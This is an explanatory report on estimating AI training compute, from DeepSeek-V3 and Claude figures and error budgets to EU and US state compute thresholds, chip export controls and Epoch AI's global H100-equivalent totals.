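DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in FP8, where the chip's peak is twice as high, so the same run reached 17% of the FP8 peak. The table shows what happens when an estimator mixes the two peaks:

| Calculation | Result (FLOP) | Compared with the count |
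|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak × 35% | 3.3e24 | 1.0 |
| FP8 peak × 17% | 3.3e24 | 1.0 |
| FP8 peak × 35% | 6.6e24 | 2.0 |
| BF16 peak × 17% | 1.6e24 | 0.5 |
| BF16 peak × 30–50% | 2.8e24–4.7e24 | 0.9–1.4 |
| FP8 peak × 30–50% | 5.7e24–9.5e24 | 1.7–2.9 |

The last row shows the easiest mistake to make. An estimator reads that DeepSeek trained in FP8, looks up the FP8 peak and applies a standard utilization rate. Each step is sensible on its own, but published utilization rates nearly always refer to the BF16 peak. Applying Epoch AI's utilization range to the BF16 peak gives a range of estimates that includes the true figure.

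The count of 3.3e24 FLOP is a little low because it leaves out attention and the extra output that DeepSeek trained alongside the main one. Nvidia's speed test of the same model implies 2.6e11 FLOP per token. At that rate, pretraining took 3.8e24 FLOP and utilization was 41% of the BF16 peak.

DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly the reported total of 2.664 million chip-hours. The total therefore looks like it was calculated from a running speed, which would leave out time lost to crashes and restarts. If so, the 35% is a rate for steady running, and an estimate based on calendar dates would need a separate allowance for lost time.

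DeepSeek listed another 124,000 chip-hours, about 5% more, for extending the model to longer texts and for post-training. It excluded earlier research and test runs from all of these figures, as Epoch AI does.

### Checking estimates against what Anthropic disclosed

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is easy to estimate because the inputs are public. Anthropic publishes none of these inputs for Claude, but it has twice corrected outsiders' estimates downwards.

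In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Anthropic then told him that it was not, and that it had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a note that Willison (2025) quotes.

The dollar figure allows a rough check. DeepSeek's report prices an H800 at $2 an hour. At that price and 35% utilization, $20–50 million buys 1.2e25 to 3.1e25 FLOP, and 1e26 FLOP would cost about $160 million. Anthropic may have paid less per hour or used other chips, but the price would have to be several times lower for "a few tens of millions" to buy 1e26 FLOP.

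According to the December 2026 statement, most of that year's Claude models took under 1e26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. This covers more models but is less exact. backslashN notes a clarification that the figure includes post-training and RL, but it is less clear whether it also includes the compute for generating synthetic training data. McCandlish named no models and gave no totals, so outsiders have only an upper limit for an unspecified majority of the models.

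Kaplan attributed the gap between estimate and reality to algorithmic progress, which has made compute a worse guide to capability than pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 1e26 FLOP on any single run. Inferring compute from benchmark scores has the same weakness. An outsider who estimates a strong Claude model's training compute from what another company would have needed will overestimate it if Anthropic's methods are better, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes they are.

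Anthropic has reasons to publicize the figure, since it supports the company's case for lower legal thresholds and makes its engineers look good. But McCandlish conceded that disclosing it hurts the company competitively, and many employees would know if it were false. The figure is probably accurate, though limited in what it covers.

### How one estimator revised a guess

Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3e26 FLOP to train. If those models are among the majority that McCandlish meant, that guess is at least three times the limit. Nesov thinks some of them are in that majority, probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8. Nesov also thinks that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 1e26 FLOP.

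The guess rests on a theory about how a developer would divide its compute. For a given budget, there is a best trade-off between a larger model and more training data. If the developer trains at that optimum with R tokens for each active weight, and the model has N active weights, it processes R × N tokens, and the count becomes:

**training compute = 6 × R × N²**

| | First guess | Revised guess | Effect on compute |
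|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per active weight (R) | 120 | 60 | 2.0 times lower |
| Active weights (N) | 650 billion | 450 billion | 2.1 times lower |
| Training compute | 3.0e26 | 7.3e25 | 4.2 times lower |

A change in model size affects the compute estimate twice, because a larger model needs more FLOP per token and more training tokens. The cut from 650 to 450 billion weights is 31%, but it accounts for half of the revision.

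Nesov also halved the number of chips and switched from FP8 to BF16, which has half the peak speed, so the hardware's total peak speed again fell fourfold. At peak, 50,000 H100s would need 35 days to perform 3.0e26 FLOP in FP8, and 25,000 would need 34 days to perform 7.3e25 FLOP in BF16. The hardware changes and the model changes describe the same reduction, so an estimator who treated the number format, chip count, data and model size as four separate corrections would cut the compute by a factor of about 17 instead of four.

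The number format matters only when the estimate is based on the hardware. Switching from FP8 to BF16 lowers an estimate of how many operations the chips could have done, but training a given model on a given number of tokens takes the same number of operations in either format.

The utilization in Nesov's revision is for serving users, so it affects the compute estimate only by changing the estimated size of the model. Nesov uses Anthropic's price per token and a plausible profit margin to estimate the cost of running the model, then uses that cost to estimate the number of active weights. If the chips run at 0.4 of their capacity instead of 0.6–0.7, each token costs more to produce, so the same price implies a smaller model. On the simple assumption that cost is proportional to active weights, lowering utilization from 0.65 to 0.4 would cut the estimate from 650 billion active weights to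 400 billion, close to the 450 billion Nesov chose.

Anthropic's limit does not confirm the revised inputs, because it is equally consistent with a model trained on many more tokens per active weight than Nesov's. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active weight and Beam on about 1,000, compared with Nesov's 60. At 400, a model could have up to about 200 billion active weights without its pretraining exceeding 1e26 FLOP.

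Nesov also applied the correction to future models, which lowered a guess for a frontier model trained on 2027 hardware by the same factor of four, from 6e27 FLOP to 1.5e27.

### An error budget

An error budget shows which input deserves the most work. Because an estimate is a product, its errors multiply, and it is easiest to handle them as logarithms. If an input probably lies between a low and a high value, its error factor f is the square root of high ÷ low, meaning that the middle of the range is at most f times too high or too low. For independent inputs:

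**combined error factor = exp(√(sum of (ln f)² over all inputs))**

Each input's share of the uncertainty is its (ln f)² divided by the sum of (ln f)² across all inputs. The ranges below are judgments, meant as rough 90% intervals.

#### When the developer publishes its hardware

Suppose a company reports training a mixture-of-experts model on a stated number of GB300s between two dates, and nothing else.

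| Input | Range | Error factor | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization (MFU) | 15–50% of BF16 peak | 1.8 | 95% |
| Productive share of the time | 75–95% | 1.1 | 4% |
| Chips in the run, given the racks | 64–72 per rack | 1.1 | 1% |
| Peak speed of the chip version | 2,250–2,500 TFLOP/s | 1.1 | 1% |

Utilization accounts for nearly all of the combined factor of 1.9, which is well within Epoch AI's "Confident" band. Further work on the estimate should go toward finding the developer's training speed or a similar run, since identifying the exact version of the chip would change almost nothing.

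Beam is only a weak check, because its measured rates helped set the range. The middle of each range gives about 6.0e24 FLOP for Beam's pretraining, which is 1.8 times the count of 3.3e24 and just within the budget.

The table has no row for number format because the utilization range is already relative to the BF16 peak, whatever format the job used. If the estimator doesn't know which peak a utilization figure refers to, the format could add a factor of two on Blackwell and would make up about a quarter of the total uncertainty. On Nvidia's Rubin chips, where the two peaks differ by a factor of up to 4.4, it would make up more than half.

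#### When the developer publishes nothing

The details of a model like Opus 4 are secret, so the estimator has to guess them. The range for the number of weights runs from half of Nesov's first guess, a size Nesov also considered, to the full guess. The range for data runs from Nesov's revised ratio to DeepSeek-V3's ratio.

| Input | Range | Error factor | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
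| Tokens per active weight | 60–400 | 2.6 | 61% |
| Active weights | 325–650 billion | 2.0 | 33% |
| RL, on top of pretraining | 10–100% | 1.3 | 6% |
| Attention and extra outputs | 0–20% | 1.1 | under 1% |

The combined factor is 3.4, which falls in Epoch AI's "Likely" band. The estimate doesn't include training utilization because it isn't calculated from hardware. The amount of training data matters most, and companies guard it closely.

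The middle of these ranges gives about 3e26 FLOP, very near Nesov's original estimate, and the bottom of the interval is about 9e25. That estimate was therefore reasonable given what outsiders knew at the time. Anthropic's limit, if it applies to Opus 4, rules out nearly all the values the budget allowed, and Nesov had to change several inputs at once to bring the estimate below it.

If a developer publishes a model's number of active weights and token count, as DeepSeek did, the only uncertain parts of the compute estimate are attention, extra outputs and reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, the estimate's error is less than 20%.

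These factors describe a single model. In an average over 100 models with independent errors, a factor of 3.4 would shrink to about 1.13. Averaging doesn't shrink errors that all the estimates share, as would happen if estimators assumed too much data per weight for every secret model or applied a utilization from 2022 to every new chip.

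## Judging whether a model or a chip crosses a legal threshold

The EU and three US states regulate AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute, so a developer's utilization can determine whether the rules apply. US export controls depend on a chip's peak specifications, regardless of utilization.

### The EU threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 1e25 FLOP has to assess and reduce its "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep it secure. The legal test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to have them, but its developer can contest this. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities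 or impact to be equivalent.

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on how people use a system, not on its training compute.

The counting rules come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

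#### What a developer has to count

The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, starting with the large pretraining run. Any later training by the same developer counts as part of the same model, so compute adds up across releases.

| Count | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the weights | Evaluations and safety testing |
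| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merged or started from | Training a "teacher" model that the new model learns to imitate |
| | Training reward models, which score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning (RL) |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
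| | Activation recomputation |

Recomputation doesn't count, so a legal estimate has to use model FLOP utilization (MFU), not utilization read from the chips' hardware counters.

The annex on counting doesn't mention the attempts that a model generates during RL, but they fit the general rule and closely resemble private synthetic data. Counting them could put Reflection's Beam over the 1e25 FLOP threshold. Its pretraining took 3.3e24 FLOP, and its RL training chips probably added 1.2e24 to 1.6e24. Another 8,400 to 8,900 chips spent four weeks generating attempts. If those chips averaged 12% of the 2,250 TFLOP/s peak that Reflection uses, they did 5.5e24 to 5.8e24 FLOP, which would bring the total just over the threshold.

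#### The formula and the permitted error

Developers may estimate compute by any method that, in their best judgment, comes within 30% of the true figure. The European Commission describes two methods, and the hardware-based one uses the same formula as outside estimators: chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization. If a developer uses several types of chip, the peak FLOP/s is the average across types, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. All operations count equally, whatever their number format.

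The architecture-based method counts operations from the model's design. For large dense language models, the Commission gives the approximation 6 × total weights × training tokens. Applying this formula to a mixture-of-experts model can greatly overstate its training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total weights, which gives 6.0e25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold. Using only its 37 billion active weights gives 3.3e24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

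The assumed computing rate can determine whether a model crosses a threshold, as one of the Commission's own examples shows. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose, a broader category with lighter duties, if it took more than 1e23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. To justify that figure, the Commission cites models including an image generator trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips. It assumed 50% utilization and a peak of 300 TFLOP/s, which gives 1.08e23 FLOP. At any utilization below 46%, the same model would have been below the threshold.

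### A run that could fall on either side

Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 H100s for 60 days. At their BF16 peak, the chips could do:

5,000 chips × 5.18 million seconds × 989e12 FLOP/s = 2.56e25 FLOP

| Average utilization | Training compute | Position against 1e25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1e24 | Under |
| 30% | 7.7e24 | Under |
| 39% | 1.0e25 | On the line |
| 50% | 1.3e25 | Over |

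The 39% is an average over all 60 days, including crashes and restarts. If the chips were productive 90% of the time, the run would need an MFU above 43% in steady running to cross the threshold. If they were productive 80% of the time, it would need an MFU above 49%.

The ranges recommended earlier for H100 runs give 8.1e24 to 1.1e25 FLOP for a dense model, which spans the legal threshold. They give 4.6e24 to 8.5e24 FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model, which is below the threshold, but post-training that added a fifth to the top of that range would put the model over it.

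Recomputation can decide whether a model this close to the threshold crosses it. If the developer recomputed all activations and used the 45% utilization rate from hardware counters, it would calculate 1.15e25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Excluding the repeated work lowers the rate to 34% and the total to 8.7e24 FLOP, which is under it.

#### Who chooses the rate

The developer chooses how to estimate the model's training compute, and must make its first estimate before the large pretraining run begins, when utilization is still a projection. If the estimate is above 1e25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing the method. Otherwise, it must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold.

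The 30% margin creates a gray area just below the threshold. A developer that estimates 7.7e24 FLOP could have a true total of up to 1.0e25. In this example, every assumed rate from 30% to 39% gives an estimate below the threshold, but the true total could be above it and still be within the permitted error. The European Commission asks for the developer's best judgment and doesn't tell it to round up.

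A standard rate from outside the company may fall outside the margin. Assuming 40% would be acceptable if the true rate were between 28% and 52%. Beam's rate was about 14% once lost time is included, so assuming 40% would have nearly tripled its pretraining compute estimate. After a run, developers know how many tokens they processed, so they have little excuse for relying on a default rate.

#### Who can check it

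The Commission's AI Office can check a developer's estimate of training compute, because developers must document their assumptions and uncertainties and give the office their technical documentation on request. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the documentation duty under certain conditions, unless the model has systemic risk. An open developer that estimates its training compute at below 1e25 floating-point operations therefore has less documentation to inspect.

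A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many there were, how long they ran and what their peak speed was. It may also be able to read their hardware counters, which would give it an upper estimate of the model's compute. Outside researchers have only what the developer publishes. The error factors from the previous section show how far an estimate must be from the threshold before it settles the question:

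| Who is estimating | Error factor | Probably under 1e25 if the estimate is below | Probably over 1e25 if the estimate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, within the EU margin | 1.3 | 7.7e24 | 1.4e25 |
| Outsider, when the developer names its chips and dates | 1.9 | 5.3e24 | 1.9e25 |
| Outsider, when the developer publishes nothing | 3.4 | 2.9e24 | 3.4e25 |

For a threshold of 1e26, an outsider could not classify a secret model whose estimated compute fell between 2.9e25 and 3.4e26, a range that probably includes many of the leading models.

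#### Arguing against the presumption

A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can present evidence that the model is not among the most advanced, such as benchmark results and details of the training data. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The Commission does not accept safety measures as an argument, because it treats them as a way to manage the risk once the rules apply.

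The level of capability that counts as "high-impact" rises as the best models improve, while the 1e25 FLOP threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model trained with 1.3e25 FLOP in late 2026 would use far less compute than the largest runs, so its developer may have a reasonable case that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The exact utilization rate would then matter less than it first appears.

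### The state thresholds

Three US states set the threshold ten times higher, at 1e26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) reuse this definition almost word for word.

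| Law | Threshold | Permitted error | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 | 30% | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 1e26 | Not stated | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 1e26 | Not stated | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1e26 | Not stated | Registration from January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives July 6, 2026, as the signing date of the Illinois law.

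All three legislatures left out the detail that the Commission put in its annex. They didn't say whether a multiply-add is one operation or two, which can change a total by a factor of two, and they didn't mention recomputation. Read literally, "operations" used in training would include repeated ones, so a run with full recomputation that took 8e25 FLOP by the EU's method would come to 1.07e26 and exceed the states' 1e26 threshold. It is also unclear whether generating synthetic data is part of the "original training run". A developer near 1e26 could pick the reading that suits it until a regulator or court settles the question.

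The words "any subsequent fine-tuning" also matter for companies that keep building on one base model. If a developer pretrains a model with 7e25 FLOP and adds 2e25 before each new release, the first two versions are under the threshold, at 7e25 and 9e25. The third reaches 1.1e26 and becomes a frontier model, even if it improves only slightly on the second.

#### Duties that follow the model

A company that trains a model using more than 1e26 operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer". Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

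Most of these duties cover only models above the threshold. California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident involving a frontier model within 15 days, but only encourages it to report incidents involving its other models. The whistleblower protections are broader and cover employees who disclose dangers from any of the company's foundation models, including smaller ones.

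#### Who checks a state count

Illinois requires the most checking. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The audit covers whether the company met its duties for each frontier model, so a good auditor would have to check how the company decided which models qualify. But a company whose own count puts all its models below 1e26 isn't a frontier developer and doesn't need an auditor.

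By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definition. It has to consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but the error factors above suggest that it does badly on verification unless the state can see the developer's records.

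New York could set clear counting rules more quickly, because the State Senate gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write regulations. The office could publish a counting method without a new law.

### What Anthropic's figure means for a 1e26 line

By Anthropic's count, most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 1e26 FLOP, so they are not frontier models under the state laws. Anthropic doesn't have to publish transparency reports for those models or report incidents that involve them. It may do so anyway, as it did before any state required it.

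The company probably still has to comply as a large frontier developer. Its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed 1e26, in which case the framework, risk summaries and whistleblower rules apply. If none of its models exceeded the threshold, a company selling some of the most capable AI in the world would fall outside the laws. California's lawmakers wrote that they wanted to track "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems", and some of the systems they had in mind now fall below the threshold.

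The same models are almost certainly covered in the EU. Nesov's revised guess for an Opus 4 model, 7.3e25 FLOP, is about seven times the EU threshold and 27% below the state threshold.

Anthropic's proposal to start at 1e25 would cover most of these models. The $500 million revenue test already spares small companies the heaviest duties, which weakens the usual objection that a lower threshold would burden them. They would still have to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents. The states could instead keep 1e26 as the test for which companies are covered and apply the duties to all of a covered company's leading models, much as California's whistleblower rules already do. That would remove most of the incentive to count a particular model's compute as below the threshold.

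### Is compute still a useful filter?

Epoch AI argued in its article on compute-based policies that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. Writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter co-wrote the article, and these laws regulate Google, but the arguments can be checked against public results.

Some kinds of compute arguably raise capability far more per FLOP than others, but a law that adds up FLOP counts them all equally. OpenAI's o1-high probably took only slightly more training compute than GPT-4o, but it scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

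The legal totals also leave out some work that makes models better. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The EU's rules exclude the teacher's training and the training of reward models, so a developer could train a model well above 1e25 FLOP, distill it and release only a small version below the threshold. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as pretraining. The EU's rules count this compute if the data are private, but Epoch AI's database doesn't, so a figure from the database can understate a model's legal total.

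According to the article, capability also depends on what happens after training. Software such as Claude Code, which gives a model access to files and tools, makes the model better at programming without adding training compute.

Newer evidence strengthens the case against fixed thresholds. If the 1.9-fold yearly gain in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments held for the largest models, a capability that took 1e26 FLOP would take 1e25 FLOP within four years.

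Epoch AI doesn't conclude that governments should drop compute thresholds. A compute figure is known before training, can be checked afterwards, and means roughly the same thing at every company. Benchmark scores are available only after a model is trained, and a developer can train for them. The most capable models will probably still come from the companies that use the most compute, so a threshold can identify models that deserve a closer look even if it can't rank them.

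The case for using a compute threshold as a filter depends on what happens to the models it misses and those it wrongly covers. The EU can correct both errors, by designating a model below the threshold or by accepting a developer's argument about one above it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. The states have no such corrections for individual models, so the flaws of compute as a measure matter more there. A lower threshold would suit the states better, because wrongly covering a model creates some paperwork for its developer, while missing one leaves a potentially dangerous model without any required oversight.

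### Export controls and peak specifications

The US measures a chip for export purposes by its total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = peak TFLOP/s × bits per operation**

The H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 in BF16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8, which differ only because of rounding. The rules use dense speeds, and the highest result across a chip's formats counts. This matters for newer chips such as Nvidia's Rubin, which scores 64,000 in BF16 but 140,000 in FP8 or NVFP4, so its legal figure is 140,000.

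In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, set the main limit for sales to China at a TPP of 4,800. Chips at or above that level need a license, as do some less powerful chips with high performance per square millimeter of silicon. A second tier of controls starts at a TPP of 2,400.

#### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after those limits came in. Its BF16 peak of 148 TFLOP/s gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its die is also large enough to keep it below the density limits.

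| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak | 148 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Memory speed | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 80 GB |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but faster memory, and memory often sets the speed when a chip writes text. For each new token, the chip has to read all of the model's active weights. Suppose one chip serves a dense model with 70 billion weights, stored in 8 bits each, to a single user:

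H20: 4.0 TB/s ÷ 70 GB = 57 tokens per second

H100: 3.35 TB/s ÷ 70 GB = 48 tokens per second

At 57 tokens per second, the model needs about 8 TFLOP/s of arithmetic, under 3% of the H20's 8-bit peak, so arithmetic does not limit the H20 here. The H20 could therefore generate text 19% faster than the H100. These speeds are upper limits based on the specification sheets, and real servers run slower.

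The H20's advantage shrinks as more users share the chip, because one read of the weights serves all of them while the arithmetic grows with each user. Ignoring the memory needed for each user's earlier text, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295. Reading long prompts and training also take a lot of arithmetic, and the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast at both. An operator could get around part of this by using H20s to write answers and stronger chips to read prompts, which is already common for large models. The 2023 limits therefore restricted training in China much more than inference.

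In April 2025, the US government extended the license requirement to the H20 and to chips that matched its memory or interconnect speed.

#### The 2026 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a memory bandwidth test. Since January 15, 2026, the agency has reviewed license applications to export a chip from the US to China or Macau case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Chips under both limits still need a license, and the agency presumes it will deny one for any chip above either limit.

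| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 40,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 19,200 | No |

The agency names the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, though the MI325X is only 0.4% under the TPP limit. The memory test doesn't change which chips in the table qualify, because those that fail it also fail on TPP. It would exclude a chip that took the H20's approach further, with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory.

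A peak specification can also rank chips in the wrong order. The MI300X has a higher TPP than the H100 but was slower in SemiAnalysis's matrix multiplication test. A peak is still a sensible basis for an export limit, because software improvements can make a chip faster for years after it is sold, as AMD's have, but can't raise its performance above the peak.

#### Checking the seller's figures

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent US laboratory with no financial interest in the deal to test a sample from each shipment in the United States. The laboratory must confirm the chip maker's figures for total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The applicant must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.

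Vendors usually want to advertise a high peak, but an exporter whose chip is near the limit has an incentive to report a low one. The laboratory's main task is therefore to check that the chip isn't faster than the application claims. For instance, a buyer could switch disabled units back on or raise a clock speed that is limited only by software. A speed test alone can't establish this, because it can understate a chip's legal TPP. The best GEMM result for the H100 in Nvidia's guide, 813 TFLOP/s, gives a TPP of about 13,000, well below its legal TPP of 15,824. The laboratory would also have to check the number of working units and the maximum clock speed.

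Other conditions limit the number of chips, which a per-chip measure can't do. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers, and exports may not delay US orders. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users based in China and several other countries.

### Renting instead of buying

Limits on shipping chips don't stop a company from using them over the internet. A Chinese developer that rented 10,000 H100s in another country for 100 days could do about 2.6e25 FLOP at 30% utilization, well over the EU's threshold.

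The US closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a license for advanced chips destined for data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. Because chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand might end up in China, the rule also requires licenses for shipments to those countries, except for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

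How an operator measures "significant" compute will affect who needs a license. Counting rented chips at their peak speed gives a figure two to five times as high as counting the FLOP a customer's jobs perform. The peak-speed count is easier to enforce, because a rental contract lists the type and number of chips and the hours, while only the customer knows what share of peak speed its jobs reach.

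## Adding up the world's AI computing capacity

AI chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from company filings, news reports and data-center records. It expresses the total in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same combined peak speed, without adjusting for utilization.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

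Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each type of chip by its peak speed in 8-bit formats, without sparsity:

**H100e = number of chips × (8-bit peak of the chip ÷ 8-bit peak of the H100)**

The H100's 8-bit peak is 1,979 TFLOP/s. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) lists Google's TPU v7 at 4,614 TFLOP/s, so each TPU v7 counts as 2.33 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it understands that companies now use them widely for inference and that major labs use them for training.

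In 2024 Epoch AI still converted chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by FP16 speed, as *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) explained. The change of format made little difference at the time, since an Nvidia A100 is worth 0.32 H100e and a GB200 is worth 2.53 in either format.

The exception is Nvidia's Rubin, which is worth 8.8 H100e per GPU by peak FP8 performance but only 4.0 by peak BF16 performance. Total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules, also gives 8.8. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter, so this discrepancy doesn't affect totals up to then. Once Rubin ships in volume, each chip will add more than twice as much to the H100e total as it would under a BF16 conversion.

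### Counting the chips

For most makers, Epoch AI divides revenue by price. Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their production. The same steps can be applied to Broadcom's fiscal third quarter of 2026, which ended around the start of August:

1. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026).
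2. In 2024 and 2025, about 65–70% of this kind of revenue came from custom AI processors and the rest from networking chips. That leaves $10.9–11.7 billion.
3. Analysts put Google's share of Broadcom's custom-processor revenue at about 90% for 2025 and 78% for 2026, or $8.5–10.5 billion here.
4. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7, based on the chip's production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. The revenue would buy 700,000–880,000 chips.
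5. At 2.33 H100e each, those chips come to 1.6–2.0 million H100e.

Epoch AI's own estimate, in Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, is that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100e. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65% in a quarter, while their total computing power doubled because Broadcom was shipping more powerful models. The estimate implies 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly above the TPU v7's 2.33. Either rounding explains the difference or some of the chips were a newer generation.

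Nvidia publishes more, so estimates of its shipments can be checked. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100 generation and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. His slide showed 6 million Blackwell "GPUs" because it counted each die separately. Epoch AI's revenue model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million chips, respectively, a net undercount of about 0.9 million H100e.

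Epoch AI relies on other evidence for the remaining makers:

- **Amazon** disclosed that it had put 1.4 million Trainium2 chips into service by early 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 2.5 million, working partly from satellite images of the data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Each Trainium2 is worth about 0.66 H100e, so the correction removed 0.7 million H100e.
- **Huawei** doesn't disclose its sales, and outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 Ascend chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses 200,000 Ascend 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs.
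- **Cambricon**, another Chinese maker, publishes unit sales in its annual report. Epoch AI infers that it sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, worth only 0.26 H100e each.

The mix of chip models can affect estimates of total computing capacity more than the number of chips does. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about which TPU generations Google had bought and when. This raised its estimate of the number of chips by 5% and its estimate of their total computing power by 36%.

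Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total. If annual sales have grown 2.5-fold each year, chips more than three years old make up about 6% of everything sold, so the error is small. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller makers and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which it thinks together add up to less than 10% of the world total.

### The totals in 2026

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). The total tripled during 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100e that year.

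The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. If the 2.5-fold rate held through 2026, that year's sales would be about 33 million H100e and the running total would pass 50 million by December.

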